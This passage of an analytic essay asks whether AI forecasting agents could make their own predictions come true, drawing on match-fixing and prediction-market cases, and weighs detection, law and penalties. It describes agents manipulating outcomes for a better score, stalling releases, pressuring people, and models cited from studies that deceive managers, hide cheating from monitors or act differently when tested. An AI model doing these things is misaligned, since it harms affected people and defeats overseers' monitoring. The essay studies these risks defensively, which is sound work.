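The last row is an easy case. Suppose a forecasting agent can write code and has an account on the site where a small project is developed. It estimates a 60% chance that the project's next version will come out by Friday. Two bugs are holding up the release. If the agent fixes both and this raises the chance to 95%, its expected Brier score improves from 0.24 to 0.0475. The work might take an hour, it deceives nobody, and the maintainers would probably welcome the fixes. The agent could also use the account to delay the release by repeatedly raising trivial objections, which could improve its score just as much.

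A model that can only search would struggle to influence the Dallas temperature question from FutureWorld, because no forecast or argument changes the air temperature, however many people read it. An agent with money and a messaging account could look for someone to hold a lighter under the thermometer. Like the Paris scheme, this would require a person willing to go to the station, and the agent would have to trust that person to keep quiet.

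## Would influence by an AI predictor be noticed?

Investigators usually catch betting schemes through a suspicious bet, an account they can trace to a person, or an event that looks unusual compared with similar ones. An AI predictor that influenced outcomes might leave none of these clues, but the company running it can monitor and test it in ways that a bookmaker can't monitor or test a customer.

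### What gives bettors away

A bet can look odd because of its size, its timing or the bettor's record. Fortune (2026) reports that Kalshi noticed a trader named Kaptur because he won nearly all his bets at long odds. Other users had also sent in tips. He was an editor on a show run by the YouTube star MrBeast. He had traded only about $4,000, and according to Kalshi, its staff froze his account before he could withdraw any profit.

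The timing of trades can be just as revealing. *From Iran to Taylor Swift* (Mitts and Ofir, 2026) describes six new Polymarket accounts that together made about $1.2 million betting on the US-Israeli strike on Iran in February 2026. One account placed its first trade 71 minutes before the news broke, when the price implied a 17% chance of a strike.

Sometimes betting looks suspicious only when many accounts are compared. Sportradar's *Integrity in Action* (2026) describes a soccer match whose odds stayed steady while several accounts that rarely bet on corner kicks staked similar sums on them within a short period. Software flagged the pattern, and analysts then confirmed that the betting was suspicious.

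Investigators then need to connect the account with someone who knew the result or could affect it. *'Survival is at stake'* (Bruggeman, Katersky and Simpson, 2026) describes how Kalshi's staff check suspicious bettors against social media, employment records and lists of paid campaign workers.

Someone may also notice that the event itself looks wrong. In Paris, the neighbouring weather stations recorded no jump in temperature, and in the Bitcoin study, part of the late price move reversed within seconds. Sports monitors can instead compare betting odds with a statistical model's forecasts. According to a case study in the REF, Britain's national assessment of university research, the two normally stay close, so a gap suggests that the match may be fixed.

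### How much the monitors catch

We can't calculate the true detection rate because nobody knows how many fixed events go unnoticed. Published counts show only how many cases monitors flag and how many lead to a further step. Sportradar and Kalshi have published such counts, as has IBIA, a betting-integrity association of betting operators, in *Football and tennis continue to dominate suspicious betting activity*.

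| Monitor and period | Flagged | Further steps |
|---|---|---|
| Sportradar, 2025 | 1,116 suspicious matches, or one in 709 | 125 sanctions |
| IBIA, 2025 | 300 suspicious betting alerts | 54 matches proven corrupt |
| Kalshi, first quarter of 2026 | more than 150 investigations | more than 20 referrals to law enforcement, 5 disciplinary actions |

Dividing one column by the other would be misleading, because one match can lead to several sanctions and a case proven in 2025 may have begun years earlier. An alert that leads to no sanction may be a false alarm or a fix that nobody could prove. Sportradar's analysts review every alert before anyone acts on it, so its total presumably excludes the false alarms they dismissed.

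The number of suspicious matches found also depends on the detection tools. Sportradar found 59 suspicious cricket matches in 2025, up from 16 the year before, and attributes the increase to both the growth of short-format competitions and its improved software, so some earlier fixes probably went undetected.

A surprising run of wins can have an innocent cause. Kalshi's customers predicted the winner of the television contest "Survivor" with remarkable accuracy, months after filming. Kalshi investigated, found no link between the large bettors and the show, and attributed the accuracy to online rumours. Although Kalshi was investigating its own market, its explanation is plausible.

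Tips clearly matter, though there seems to be no published figure for the share of cases that start with one. Sports and Crime's *Can Anonymous Whistleblowers in Sport Really Expose Match-Fixing?* describes an email sent to the Mexican Football Federation in late 2024 with a video of players and gamblers negotiating fixes. Betting monitors confirmed irregular wagers only afterwards. According to DeFi Rate's *Kalshi Adds Employment Checks, New Safeguards To Fight Prediction Market Insider Trading*, traders on social media gave early warning of several cases that later led to enforcement or criminal charges. In one of them, prosecutors charged a Google employee over Polymarket bets on Google search trends.

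### Searching every Polymarket account

Polymarket's trades are public, so researchers can search all of them for suspicious patterns. Most of these searches look for insider trading, but a bettor who had fixed an event would often have the same record of unlikely wins.

Mitts and Ofir scored bets on features such as size, timing and profit. According to *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (Nechepurenko, 2026), they flagged 210,718 account-market pairs, with total profits of about $143 million. In a separate search, Gómez-Cram and colleagues flagged 1,950 of 1.72 million accounts as possible insiders. The lists differ so much in length partly because the first contains account-market pairs and the second contains accounts. Neither has a known false-alarm rate.

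One known case gives a rough test of Mitts and Ofir's list. According to a news story reposted by newscontroller (2026), one account's gains closely matched those attributed to a person charged in Israel. The account's most suspicious trade ranked 3,662nd on the list. That is within the top 2%, but an investigator working down from the top would have had to check 3,661 other entries first.

Nechepurenko instead measured how far a market's price had moved towards the right answer before the news came out. The method could score only one of 32 markets with publicly documented insider cases. It couldn't classify 14 of them because words such as "strike" or "custody" left it unclear exactly when the event had happened. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026) compares such methods and warns that one of them, by design, excludes people who trade on a single secret.

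*Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026), by the research group Anti-Corruption Data Collective, examines large bets on outcomes priced at 35 cents or less. Overall, 14% of these bets won, compared with 52% in markets on military action. Among accounts betting on elections and similar public votes, where inside knowledge is unlikely, 11% won nearly all their long shots, compared with 18% of accounts betting on decisions by small groups, such as military commands. If the 11% reflects luck, then about six in ten of the near-perfect accounts in the markets on small-group decisions were probably lucky too.

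A follow-up, the Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Prediction market traders mimic potential military insiders, threatening operational security*, singled out 152 highly successful, specialised accounts in the military markets. The researchers tried to trace the owners through their payments but could not follow the money past wallets that pool many users' funds. Polymarket's main exchange does not require customers to identify themselves.

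### What an AI predictor wouldn't leave behind

A predictor scored on accuracy places no bets, so investigators can't look for unusually large or well-timed ones. It also has the same motive on every question, so its motive can't help them identify the few events it may have influenced.

No one loses money when an AI predictor's forecast comes true, so it has no equivalent of the rival bettors who questioned the Spotify chart. Rivals on a forecasting leaderboard might complain about a suspicious winner, but they would have little evidence.

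The main evidence left is the score, and successful influence improves it. Suppose 100 events each have a 70% chance of happening. A predictor that doesn't influence them forecasts 70% for each, about 70 happen, and its expected Brier score is 0.21. A second predictor raises each chance to 80% and forecasts 80%. About 80 happen, and its expected score is 0.16. Both sets of forecasts match how often the events happened, and the second predictor looks like the better forecaster. Boeken and colleagues define a forecast as correct if it matches the chances after it has been made, so a self-fulfilling forecast counts as correct.

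An odd-looking event could still reveal the influence, as happened in Paris. But a predictor scored without reference to the market price gains most easily by making likely outcomes a little likelier, and nobody investigates when a favourite wins. The Bitcoin researchers could point to hundreds of upsets that should almost never have happened. A predictor scored against the market price would gain more from upsets, so its interference would be easier to spot.

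Comparing events with an independent model, as sports monitors do, wouldn't be conclusive either. If events keep turning out closer to the predictor's forecasts than to the model's, the predictor may be influencing them, or it may just be the better forecaster, which is what developers are trying to build.

### What a developer can check

A developer can keep a complete log of a model's searches, messages and other actions, which no bookmaker has for its customers. With that log, an investigator could check whether an agent that forecast a small software project's release date had also worked on the code. If the model could only search, the investigator could rule out direct action, but not the possibility that publishing the forecast affected the outcome.

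The developer can also replay a run, which someone investigating a suspicious football match cannot do. Researchers studying Mythos 5's attack on a software project replayed the run many times, changing what the model knew. A forecaster's developer could replay a run in which the agent wrote to a council member, with and without the instruction that accuracy would decide its score. If the agent wrote in 30 of 100 replays with the instruction and 10 of 100 without it, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance.

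A model may behave differently in a replay if it suspects a test. Logs and replays also work poorly for detecting influence through published forecasts, where the model only answers the question.

### Publishing half the forecasts

A sealed forecast is one that the developer records and scores but shows to no one until the event is over. Sealing a random half of a predictor's forecasts shows whether publication affects the events. With 1,000 questions, the test would run as follows:

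1. The predictor submits a forecast for every question while it is still open.
2. The developer then draws 500 questions at random, publishes those forecasts and seals the other 500.
3. When all the events are over, the developer compares the average Brier scores of the two halves.

Because the draw comes after the forecasts, the predictor can't adjust its answers to it. If publication has no effect, the two averages will differ only by chance. The published half will score better if publishing forecasts tends to make them come true, and worse if people act to prevent what the forecasts warn of.

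The size of the gap that this test could detect depends on how much scores vary. Suppose the forecasts are well calibrated and spread evenly between 0% and 100%. The average Brier score is then 0.167, and the standard deviation of individual scores is 0.197. The standard error of the gap, which measures how far luck typically moves it, is

0.197 × √(1/500 + 1/500) ≈ 0.0125

Luck alone would produce a gap larger than 0.024, in either direction, about one time in 20. For the measured gap to have an 80% chance of exceeding that threshold, the true gap has to be about 0.035, or a fifth of the average score. To produce a true gap that large, every published forecast would have to shift the probability of its event roughly 8 percentage points towards the outcome it favours.

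A test on 1,000 questions could miss a large influence. It would detect only about four times in ten a gap of 0.0213, which is how much the model trained by Turtel and colleagues improved. Sorting the questions by difficulty before the draw would help only slightly, because about six-sevenths of the variation comes from how the events happen to turn out.

The smallest detectable gap shrinks slowly as questions are added. Detecting a gap of 0.01 would take about 12,000 questions, or just under six weeks at FutureWorld's rate of roughly 320 settled questions a day. In practice it would take longer, because several questions about the same city's weather provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated questions.

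The test would also miss an agent that acts on events directly. If the agent fixes the bugs holding up a software release, its forecast improves whether or not anyone publishes the forecast, so the gap stays at zero. To detect this kind of influence, the developer could give the agent tools that can send messages or change files on a random half of the questions and read-only tools on the rest. A better score with the fuller tools wouldn't prove influence, though, because an agent that can email an expert may learn more. The developer could use the agent's logs to help distinguish influence from learning.

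### Testing with random forecasts

In *Actions Have Consequences*, Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026) developed a more direct test of whether yes/no predictions change outcomes. Their method gives each case a prediction of yes or no at random and compares how often the event happens in the two groups. A standard statistical test then shows whether the difference is larger than chance would explain. The predictions have to be random because events happen more often after a yes from any good forecaster, even one that doesn't influence them.

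They also worked out how many cases the test needs. If s is the sum of the two groups' event rates and g is the difference between them, the number in each group is

N = 3.84 × s(2 − s) / (2g²)

Suppose an event happens 45% of the time after a random "no" and 55% after a random "yes". The formula then gives 192 cases in each group. If the difference is only 5 points, it gives 768. At these sizes the test would still miss the effect about half the time, and roughly doubling them gives an 80% chance of detection. With 500 cases in each group and rates near 50%, the test could reliably find a difference of about 9 points.

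Gower-Winter and Krempl call combinations of effects that are too small to detect with the available cases "regions of indistinguishability". In their simulations, ten cases per group were enough when the prediction changed the outcome drastically, but 10,000 were too few when the two rates were almost equal.

They also tried the method on real records from the Japanese fashion site Zozotown, which had placed some recommended items at random on the left, centre or right of the page. Placement stood in for the prediction and a click for the outcome. In the full data, placement affected clicks in the men's section but not in the women's. The men's effect was tiny and clicks were rare, so the test detected it in only 5% of random samples of 1,000, no better than the false alarm rate the test allows. It detected the effect in 52% of samples of 100,000. In the women's section, where there was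 apparently no effect, the test reported one in at most about 4% of samples.

Random predictions are unacceptable where people rely on them, as patients do on a hospital's risk scores. A sealed-forecast test publishes only the predictor's real forecasts, but it withholds useful ones from people who might need them. Both tests can also miss influence that works in opposite directions. If a high forecast makes loan defaults more likely and hospital readmissions less likely, the two effects may cancel out in the average. Analyzing each subject separately would avoid this but leave fewer questions for each comparison.

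### Too few elections, too many logs

These tests work best on frequent, ordinary events. Suppose a predictor forecasts 20 important elections and the developer seals ten of the forecasts. Under the same assumptions as before, the gap would have to be about 0.25 for an 80% chance of detection. But the average score is 0.167, so even if the published forecasts were perfect, the expected gap would be only that large.

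The test would also miss a predictor that rarely interferes. The Brier score on one question can change by at most 1 point, so fixing the outcomes of five of the 500 published events could change the average by no more than 0.01. A random draw can reveal weak influence across many events, but someone has to read the logs to find a single serious act.

A simple filter on a predictor's outgoing messages could catch an email to a councillor, but influence through ordinary conversation is much harder to spot in the logs. If a model tells a million people that petrol will "probably" run short, each answer may look reasonable to a monitor, and only a comparison across many answers would show a slant.

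The developer could test for a slant by asking the model about petrol many times. In every run, the developer would tell the model that it had forecast a shortage, and in half of the runs would add that the forecast would be scored. More alarming answers in that half would suggest that the model was trying to make its forecast come true.

### Who could find out

Influence by an AI predictor should generally be easier to detect than match-fixing, provided the developer looks for it. The developer knows which model made the forecast, has a record of what it did and can run controlled tests on it. This advantage is greatest when an agent acts through logged tools, or when there are thousands of published forecasts on similar questions. It largely disappears for a rare event such as a national election, where the developer has little more evidence than a sports monitor has from one suspicious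 match.

Outsiders would find influence by an AI predictor harder to detect than manipulation by bettors. They could study the Bitcoin contracts and the military long shots because Polymarket's trades are public. With an AI predictor, they may see only its forecasts and its score, and a good score is no reason for suspicion. The developer has a commercial reason to accept a good score without asking how the model got it.

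Betting exchanges that police themselves raise a similar worry. In *Kalshi's New Market Integrity Protocols are a Good Start*, Helling quotes fraud expert Tasha Mac, who distinguishes Kalshi's commitment to honest markets from independent verification that its controls work. An outside assessor of an AI predictor would need access to the logs and the power to decide which forecasts to seal.

A forecasting tournament could run part of the check without the developer's logs by collecting every entry privately and publishing a random half. This would work only if developers agreed not to publish the same forecasts elsewhere, and it still wouldn't detect anything their agents did that affected the events.

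## Can law and punishment deter an AI predictor?

Detection deters a bettor only if a penalty is likely to follow. Governments and exchanges have several ways to penalise people who fix events, though legislators wrote most of the relevant laws to address other schemes.

### Which laws cover fixing an event

US law has no single offence of fixing an event that people have bet on. On a regulated exchange such as Kalshi, the CFTC relies mainly on its Rule 180.1. *Prediction Markets and Market Misconduct* (Levin, Deegan and colleagues, 2026) explains that the rule prohibits intentional or reckless deceit in connection with a swap, a category in which the CFTC includes event contracts. Trading on information that others lack is not an offence in itself. For example, a farmer who sells grain futures after looking at the crop is using the market as intended. A separate ban on price manipulation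 is harder to enforce, because the CFTC generally has to prove that the trader specifically intended to create an artificial price.

Criminal prosecutors mostly use general laws against fraud and bribery. Jay Clayton, the chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan, answered "No" when asked whether traders on prediction markets were beyond the reach of the fraud statutes, according to *The Absolute Insider Mess of Prediction Markets* (Dubach, 2026). In the Paris case, Météo-France's complaint alleged tampering with an automated data processing system, which is not a betting offence, according to DL News.

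| Rule or offence | What it covers | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| CFTC Rule 180.1 | intentional or reckless deceit in connection with an event contract | repayment of profits, civil fines, trading bans |
| US wire fraud | a scheme to defraud that uses electronic communications | up to 20 years in prison |
| US sports bribery | bribing someone to influence a sporting contest | up to 5 years in prison |
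| French penal code, article 323-2 | obstructing or distorting a data processing system | up to 5 years in prison and a €150,000 fine |
| Kalshi Rule 5.17(z) | trading with any influence over the outcome | fines, suspension, expulsion |

Kalshi's rule is by far the broadest. The law firm Akin notes in *CFTC Targets George Santos for Manipulative Trading in State of the Union* (2026) that a trader can break it without misusing information, breaching a duty or trying to move a price.

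### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

In the clearest recent prosecution for outcome manipulation, federal prosecutors charged two Cleveland Guardians pitchers, Emmanuel Clase and Luis Ortiz, in November 2025 with rigging pitches for bettors. A pitcher can do this alone by throwing outside the strike zone. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York, said the bettors had staked hundreds of thousands of dollars. Major League Baseball had already noticed unusually heavy betting during games in which the two men pitched, and Fortune (2025) reported that the most serious charges carried up to 20 years in prison. On 7 December 2026, a jury convicted Clase of conspiring with gamblers. It convicted Ortiz of a money laundering conspiracy and acquitted him of three other conspiracy charges (Neumeister, 2026, *Cleveland Guardians pitchers Emmanuel Clase and Luis Ortiz convicted in gambling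 conspiracy*).

Former NBA player Jontay Porter owed an estimated $456,000 in fines and restitution after pleading guilty to wire fraud, according to CBS Sports' *Ex-NBA player Jontay Porter pleads guilty for wire fraud after betting scandal*. In January 2026, Timothy McCormack, one of the gamblers, received the first prison sentence in the wider case. He got two years, after prosecutors had asked for four and the defence for none, according to Field Level Media's *Gambler sentenced to 2 years in prison for NBA betting scandal* (2026).

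On 31 July 2026, the CFTC settled its first case of manipulation on a prediction market, against George Santos. He agreed to repay about $17,500 in profits, pay a penalty of the same size and stay off CFTC-registered exchanges for three years. According to Akin, the agency didn't call this insider trading because the confidential information was Santos's own travel plans, which he could not steal from himself. An aide who learned of a cancelled flight and traded on it might have been guilty of insider trading. The CFTC's order cited Santos's power over the event, though much of his misconduct was price manipulation. Kalshi had found the trades, investigated them and referred the matter to the CFTC, according to Foley & Lardner (2026).

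Kalshi has also punished people for much smaller trades. It fined a candidate for governor of California $2,246.36 and a Senate candidate in Virginia $6,229.30 for trading on their own races, and suspended both for five years. JD Supra's *Prediction Market Surveillance* notes that the CFTC took no action of its own in some of Kalshi's cases because the trades involved so little money.

Most of the other prominent cases concern insider trading. In April 2026 the CFTC filed its first insider-trading complaint over event contracts, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, accusing Gannon Van Dyke, a US soldier, of using classified information to bet on the capture of Nicolás Maduro, then president of Venezuela. Tupikova (2026), in *Polymarket Referred Dozens of Its Own Traders to the Justice Department*, puts his winnings at more than $400,000 on a stake of $33,000. Van Dyke has pleaded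 not guilty to the parallel criminal charges, and Law360's *CFTC Weighs In On Criminal Case Over Soldier's Maduro Bet* reports that he has asked the court to dismiss them. The case against Michele Spagnuolo, the Google employee charged over bets on search trends, may help settle how far US law reaches trading abroad, according to Law360's *Prediction Market Case Will Test US Insider Trading Reach*. In February 2026 Israeli authorities indicted two people over bets that drew on military intelligence.

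None of these insider cases depends on whether the trader changed the event. Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) reports that in March 2026 the CFTC's head of enforcement named insider trading first among five priorities and market manipulation second, describing manipulation as a concern particularly in energy markets. Outside sport, authorities have much less experience punishing people who change an outcome than people who trade on early knowledge of it.

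### The chance of detection and the size of the penalty

The last term of the bettor's condition, the chance of detection times the penalty, comes from the economist Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment: An Economic Approach* (1968), which treats an offender as someone who compares expected gains with expected costs. To a person who is indifferent to risk, a 10% chance of losing $50,000 is as bad as a 1% chance of losing $500,000. Catching people is expensive, and collecting a large fine costs little more than collecting a small one, so Becker's reasoning implies few investigators and heavy fines, up to what offenders can pay.

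The Santos penalties show how likely detection may have to seem before a fine deters. The CFTC took about $35,000 from him, twice what he made. On money alone, that would deter only someone who put the chance of detection above 50%. Kalshi's own penalty, about four times his profit, lowers that threshold to 25% by itself, and the two together lower it to about 17%.

Later research suggests that the chance of detection matters more than Becker's equal weighting implies. In his review *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), the criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded that the certainty of getting caught deters people far more effectively than the severity of the punishment. Chalfin and McCrary's *Criminal Deterrence* (2017) found good evidence that more police reduce crime and much weaker evidence that harsher sentences do. Many people don't know what the penalty is, and a fifteenth year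 in prison is too distant to matter much to someone deciding whether to commit a crime now.

The risk of losing his career and his freedom didn't stop Clase, one of baseball's best relief pitchers. But court cases include only the people whom the law failed to deter. In Paris, the threat of five years in prison is a weak deterrent if the police can't find whoever heated the sensor.

Deterrence therefore needs someone who foresees the penalty, wants to avoid it, and can be identified by the authorities. Santos may not have met even the first condition. His lawyer said he had never bet on a prediction market before, according to The Block's *Former Rep. George Santos agrees to pay $35,000 in CFTC settlement* (2026), so he may not have known how closely Kalshi watches its traders.

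### Could a model mind a penalty?

A language model can foresee a penalty in the sense that it can read about one and take it into account. *Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure* (Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn, 2023) tested this with GPT-4, which has long since been superseded. GPT-4 managed a simulated share portfolio under pressure to perform and received an inside tip about a merger. It often traded on the tip and then hid the reason from its manager, but did so less often when told that the risk of getting caught was higher.

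This resembles deterrence, but the model had no money to lose and could not be imprisoned. It presumably responded to the risk because it had learned from human writing how a trader in that position would reason. Such a response may be useful, but it could disappear after a different kind of training. A developer also can't assume that a threat in the instructions will outweigh a strong incentive in the score. Mythos 5 sometimes attacked the software project even after researchers had told it not to.

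Punishment also works by incapacitation, which prevents a person from repeating the offence. The NBA's life ban stopped Porter from fixing another game, whether or not it frightened other players. Incapacitation is easier with an AI. A developer can take away a model's messaging tools, retrain it or withdraw it, and the change can reach every copy that the developer runs. This works even if the model can't foresee the punishment or wouldn't mind it. But it happens only after someone has noticed a problem, and it doesn't reach copies of an openly released model on other people's computers.

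### Who else could answer for it?

The developer or operator can pay a fine and has lawyers to explain what might lead to one. But liability for manipulation usually depends on what the defendant intended. Suppose a company trains an agent to trade on forecasts, and the agent finds that emailing a project's maintainers makes its "no" contracts pay. Nobody at the company asked for this or knew about it.

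In *Machine Learning, Market Manipulation, and Collusion on Capital Markets* (2021), Azzutti, Ringe and Stiehl argue that self-learning trading systems could arrive at manipulative strategies that no human designed, and that legal tests of intent and causation, made for human traders, would fit such cases badly. Fletcher argues in *Deterring Algorithmic Manipulation* (2021) that punishment for this kind of manipulation is too uncertain to deter anyone, because an algorithm can't legally form an intention and investigators can rarely establish what the person behind it intended.

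In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), Dou, Goldstein and Ji simulated simple reinforcement-learning programs trading against one another. The programs kept their profits above the competitive level without any agreement, communication or instruction to collude. In some conditions, they did so by learning to punish a rival that traded too aggressively. In others, they all wrongly learned to avoid aggressive trading because of early bad luck. It would be hard to tell these cases apart with a test of intent, though traders on the other side lose money in both.

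Rule 180.1 requires only recklessness, which partly solves this problem. The CFTC found that Santos had acted "willfully or, at the very least, recklessly". A developer that had read logs of its agent pressuring council members and released it anyway could probably be called reckless. One that had never opened the logs would have a better defence, although a court might also regard a deliberate refusal to look as reckless. A rule that depends on what developers knew therefore gives them even less reason to investigate a suspiciously good score, when they had little reason to begin with.

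In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (2024), Ayres and Balkin argue that the law should judge AI systems by objective standards of conduct, not by their state of mind, and should ask whether the people who built and used them took reasonable care. For a forecasting agent, reasonable care might include keeping logs and checking them for messages to people who can affect the outcome.

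Rule 180.1 applies to deceit in connection with a trade, and a predictor graded by Brier score doesn't trade. If it made a forecast come true by deceiving someone, and neither it nor its operator held a contract, the rule would probably not apply. Authorities would have to rely on general laws against bribery, threats, fraud or computer tampering. Those laws would cover an agent that paid someone to heat a thermometer, but not one that wrote a persuasive and truthful letter to a councillor.

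When an agent trades, the user is the easiest of the three to identify, because the account is in the user's name. Kalshi's rule has no exception for people who didn't know they had influence, so a customer whose agent had influenced an event could plausibly be in breach without knowing it. Fining such customers would give them a reason to choose agents with tighter controls, which would put some pressure on developers, but it would also punish the person who knew least. If nobody uses a forecaster to trade, there is no account and often no user to fine.

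### Liability without intent

Some recent proposals would make companies pay for harm whether or not they intended it. One is the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes in Transformer, an AI policy news outlet. The Act would make developers liable for their models' actions against third parties, even if unintended. That rule would apply to the software maintainer whom Mythos 5 tried to pressure, if he had suffered a loss. The draft has one Republican backer so far, and most of its measures would start only after 18 months.

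California has a narrower law, AB 316, which took effect in January 2026. It stops companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending themselves by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The person suing must still prove everything else, including fault where the claim requires it. The European Union's revised directive on defective products covers software and applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. It doesn't require proof of fault, but it compensates only for injury, damage to property and loss of data, so a trader who lost a bet because someone's AI had changed the result would get nothing under it.

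Liability of this kind works best when influence does visible damage to one victim. If a forecaster made a bank run more likely, depositors might lose a great deal and have a strong reason to sue, although they would have to prove the forecast made a difference. When a predictor only nudges an event that was already likely, any harm is spread over many people, and perhaps none of them knows about it or loses enough to hire a lawyer.

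### Punishing the model through its score

A developer has one penalty that a model's training does respond to, which is to deduct points. The bettor's condition then applies with points in place of dollars. Influence pays if

improvement in score > chance of detection × points deducted

Suppose an AI predictor gains 0.2025 points on average by raising an event's probability from 50% to 95%, and the developer detects one in ten such attempts. To deter the predictor, the deduction for a detected attempt has to exceed 2.025 points, about twice the worst possible score on a question. If the developer detects one in a hundred, the deduction has to exceed 20.25 points.

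Becker's cheap combination of rare detection and heavy fines works badly here partly because of false alarms. Suppose an honest agent emails experts to improve its forecasts, and the monitor mistakes one such email in a thousand for an attempt to influence the outcome. A deduction of 20.25 points would then lower the agent's score by an average of 0.020 per question, nearly as much as Turtel and colleagues' model gained from training. The agent would therefore learn to stop consulting experts unless they helped it a great deal.

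The other reason is that reinforcement learning acts only on penalties that have occurred. A person can fear prison without having served a sentence, whereas the program that updates a model subtracts points only when the monitor has caught something. If the model attempts influence in 100 rollouts and the monitor catches 1% of attempts, there is a 37% chance that it catches none. In that case, training strengthens every attempt that worked and penalises none. Frequent detection with modest deductions is therefore far more dependable for a trained model than rare detection with huge ones. Evidence on human offenders also favours frequent detection over severe punishment, though for different reasons.

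Penalties can also teach a model to hide its misbehaviour from a monitor. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI studied a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks, for instance by making tests pass without solving the problem. Its written reasoning often included its plan to cheat, which a second model could detect. When the researchers penalised reasoning that revealed such plans, the model still cheated in many cases but stopped writing down its plans.

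A forecaster could change in the same way. If the developer penalised emails to council members, later versions might stop sending them, or might send messages that looked like requests for information but still nudged the reader. Either change would reduce the number of alerts.

More encouragingly, in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 to reason about written principles against covert action before acting. Across a wide range of tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. However, the trained model also remarked more often that it might be in a test, and this awareness accounted for some of the fall. The training evidently helped, but probably by less than these figures suggest.

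A developer can limit the damage by keeping one method of detection out of training. It might penalise the model for what appears in its logs, and use the gap between sealed and published forecasts only to measure influence. If alerts in the logs fell while that gap stayed the same, the model would have learned to avoid the monitor. This safeguard stops working if the developer also trains on the gap, or keeps trying new versions until one passes.

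### Training agents to obey the law

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose applying the law before any offence happens. They argue that AI agents in high-stakes settings, such as government, should refuse to break a broad set of laws, including core parts of criminal and constitutional law, even when the person they work for orders them to. Older proposals to build law into software required programmers to translate statutes into code, but they point out that language models can read statutes and reason about them directly. They also suggest that the law could place duties on an AI agent without granting it any rights, so a court could call its conduct illegal even though the agent could not be a defendant in the usual sense.

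This would remove the worst ways for a forecasting agent to influence an event. A law-following agent would not bribe a goalkeeper, tamper with a weather station or threaten a journalist, however much its score would improve. It would obey the law even if it did not expect to be caught, so the proposal doesn't depend on Becker's calculation as a fine does.

Sceptics see several problems with requiring AI agents to obey the law. Many offences depend on intent, so an agent told to avoid fraud faces the same difficulty as a court deciding whether it has committed fraud. Laws also conflict between countries. For example, betting on Polymarket is lawful in some places but blocked in France. An agent that refused to act whenever the law was unclear would be of little use, but one that trusted its own reading might find a convenient interpretation when its score depended on it. Requiring agents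 to obey only core criminal law avoids many of these problems, since most people know without legal advice that bribery is wrong.

The harder objection is that developers would have to train the agent to obey the law, and any weakness in that training would weaken its obedience. An agent that had learned only to look law-abiding to its monitors would pass the same checks as one that obeyed the law. Training on outcomes would also keep rewarding any successful offence that went unnoticed, so developers would have to keep testing whether the agent still obeyed.

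Many ways of influencing an outcome are legal. The agent that fixed two bugs to get a software project released by Friday broke no law, and neither would a model that chose the best-scoring of several forecasts that would each come true if made. Kalshi had to go further than the criminal law to deal with bettors who could also influence outcomes legally.

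## Which betting rules on contracts, participants and stakes have a workable counterpart?

Fines and bans come after someone has changed an event. An exchange can also make manipulation harder beforehand by choosing which events people may bet on, how contracts settle, who may trade and how much they may stake. The developer of an AI predictor makes similar choices about its questions, answer key, tools and rewards.

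All of these safeguards face the same difficulty. People most want forecasts of decisions that are still open, such as whether a council will close a library or a government will raise a tariff, but someone can still change those outcomes. A safeguard that works only by excluding such forecasts removes much of the reason for having a forecaster.

### What a US exchange may list

US law lets an exchange list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation". *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), a rule the CFTC proposed in June, explains how this works in practice. The exchange assesses its own contract, certifies that it complies with the law, and may open trading on the next business day. If CFTC staff doubt the certification, the agency can halt the contract while it contests the certification or seeks to change the terms. It can also bring an enforcement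 case. Exchanges earn fees from trading, so they have a reason to judge their own contracts generously.

The statute's definition of a suitable event includes the phrase "beyond the control of the parties". McCarthy attached much the same condition to scoring rules in 1956.

Congress also let the CFTC block contracts that involve unlawful activity, terrorism, assassination, war or gaming, if it finds them contrary to the public interest. *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook* (Gayed, 2026) reports that the agency proposed banning all such contracts in 2024, withdrew that plan in February 2026, and approved a case-by-case test on 4 December. The final rule takes effect 60 days after official publication. Under the rule, a contract involves gaming only if it is settled by something that happens in a game, so the test covers a bet on touchdowns but not one on attendance at the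 same game.

Sport makes up a large part of this market. Gayed puts trading in sports contracts at about $6 billion in December 2025 alone.

In the June proposal, the CFTC favoured sports contracts that settle on broad results, such as final scores, season records and a player's statistics over a whole game. It reasoned that many actions contribute to such a result, and that anyone trying to fix it would play in a noticeably odd way. It expected to reject contracts on a single pitch, a referee's call, an injury or a fight, since one person can decide these. The Cleveland pitchers' case involved bets on single pitches.

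The CFTC seems too relaxed about individual statistics, since Jontay Porter could fix his own by leaving games early. His exits were visible, as the CFTC reasoned they would be, but it was the size of the bet that alarmed the bookmaker.

The CFTC also listed elections, legislative votes, appointments, awards and economic statistics as generally outside the public-interest test, though these include the events that matter most to many people. A contract on the vote of a nine-member council would face only the general duty, which the exchange applies to itself. The agency left these events out because businesses face risks from new laws and tariffs that they can't insure against in other markets, and because blocking a popular contract may send traders to a foreign exchange with less supervision.

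### Screening a forecaster's questions

For a trained system, the counterpart to rules on contracts is to screen questions by how easily one actor could change the answer. Current filters don't do this. Han and colleagues use a language model to apply three filters to FutureWorld's questions: whether public evidence can settle the question, whether the event is meaningful, and whether the question is safe to publish. A question about a vote that depends on one undecided councillor could pass all three. The second filter may favour such questions, because many meaningful events are decisions.

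A fourth filter could reject a question if the answer to any of these is yes:

- Do only a few people decide the result?
- Could the model, with the tools it has, contact one of them or change something that affects the result?
- Will anyone who can affect the result see the forecast while it still matters?

FutureWorld's question about the high temperature in Dallas would pass. A question about a small software project's release date would fail if the model could contribute code. A question about a national election would probably pass for a model whose forecasts stay private, but not for one with millions of readers.

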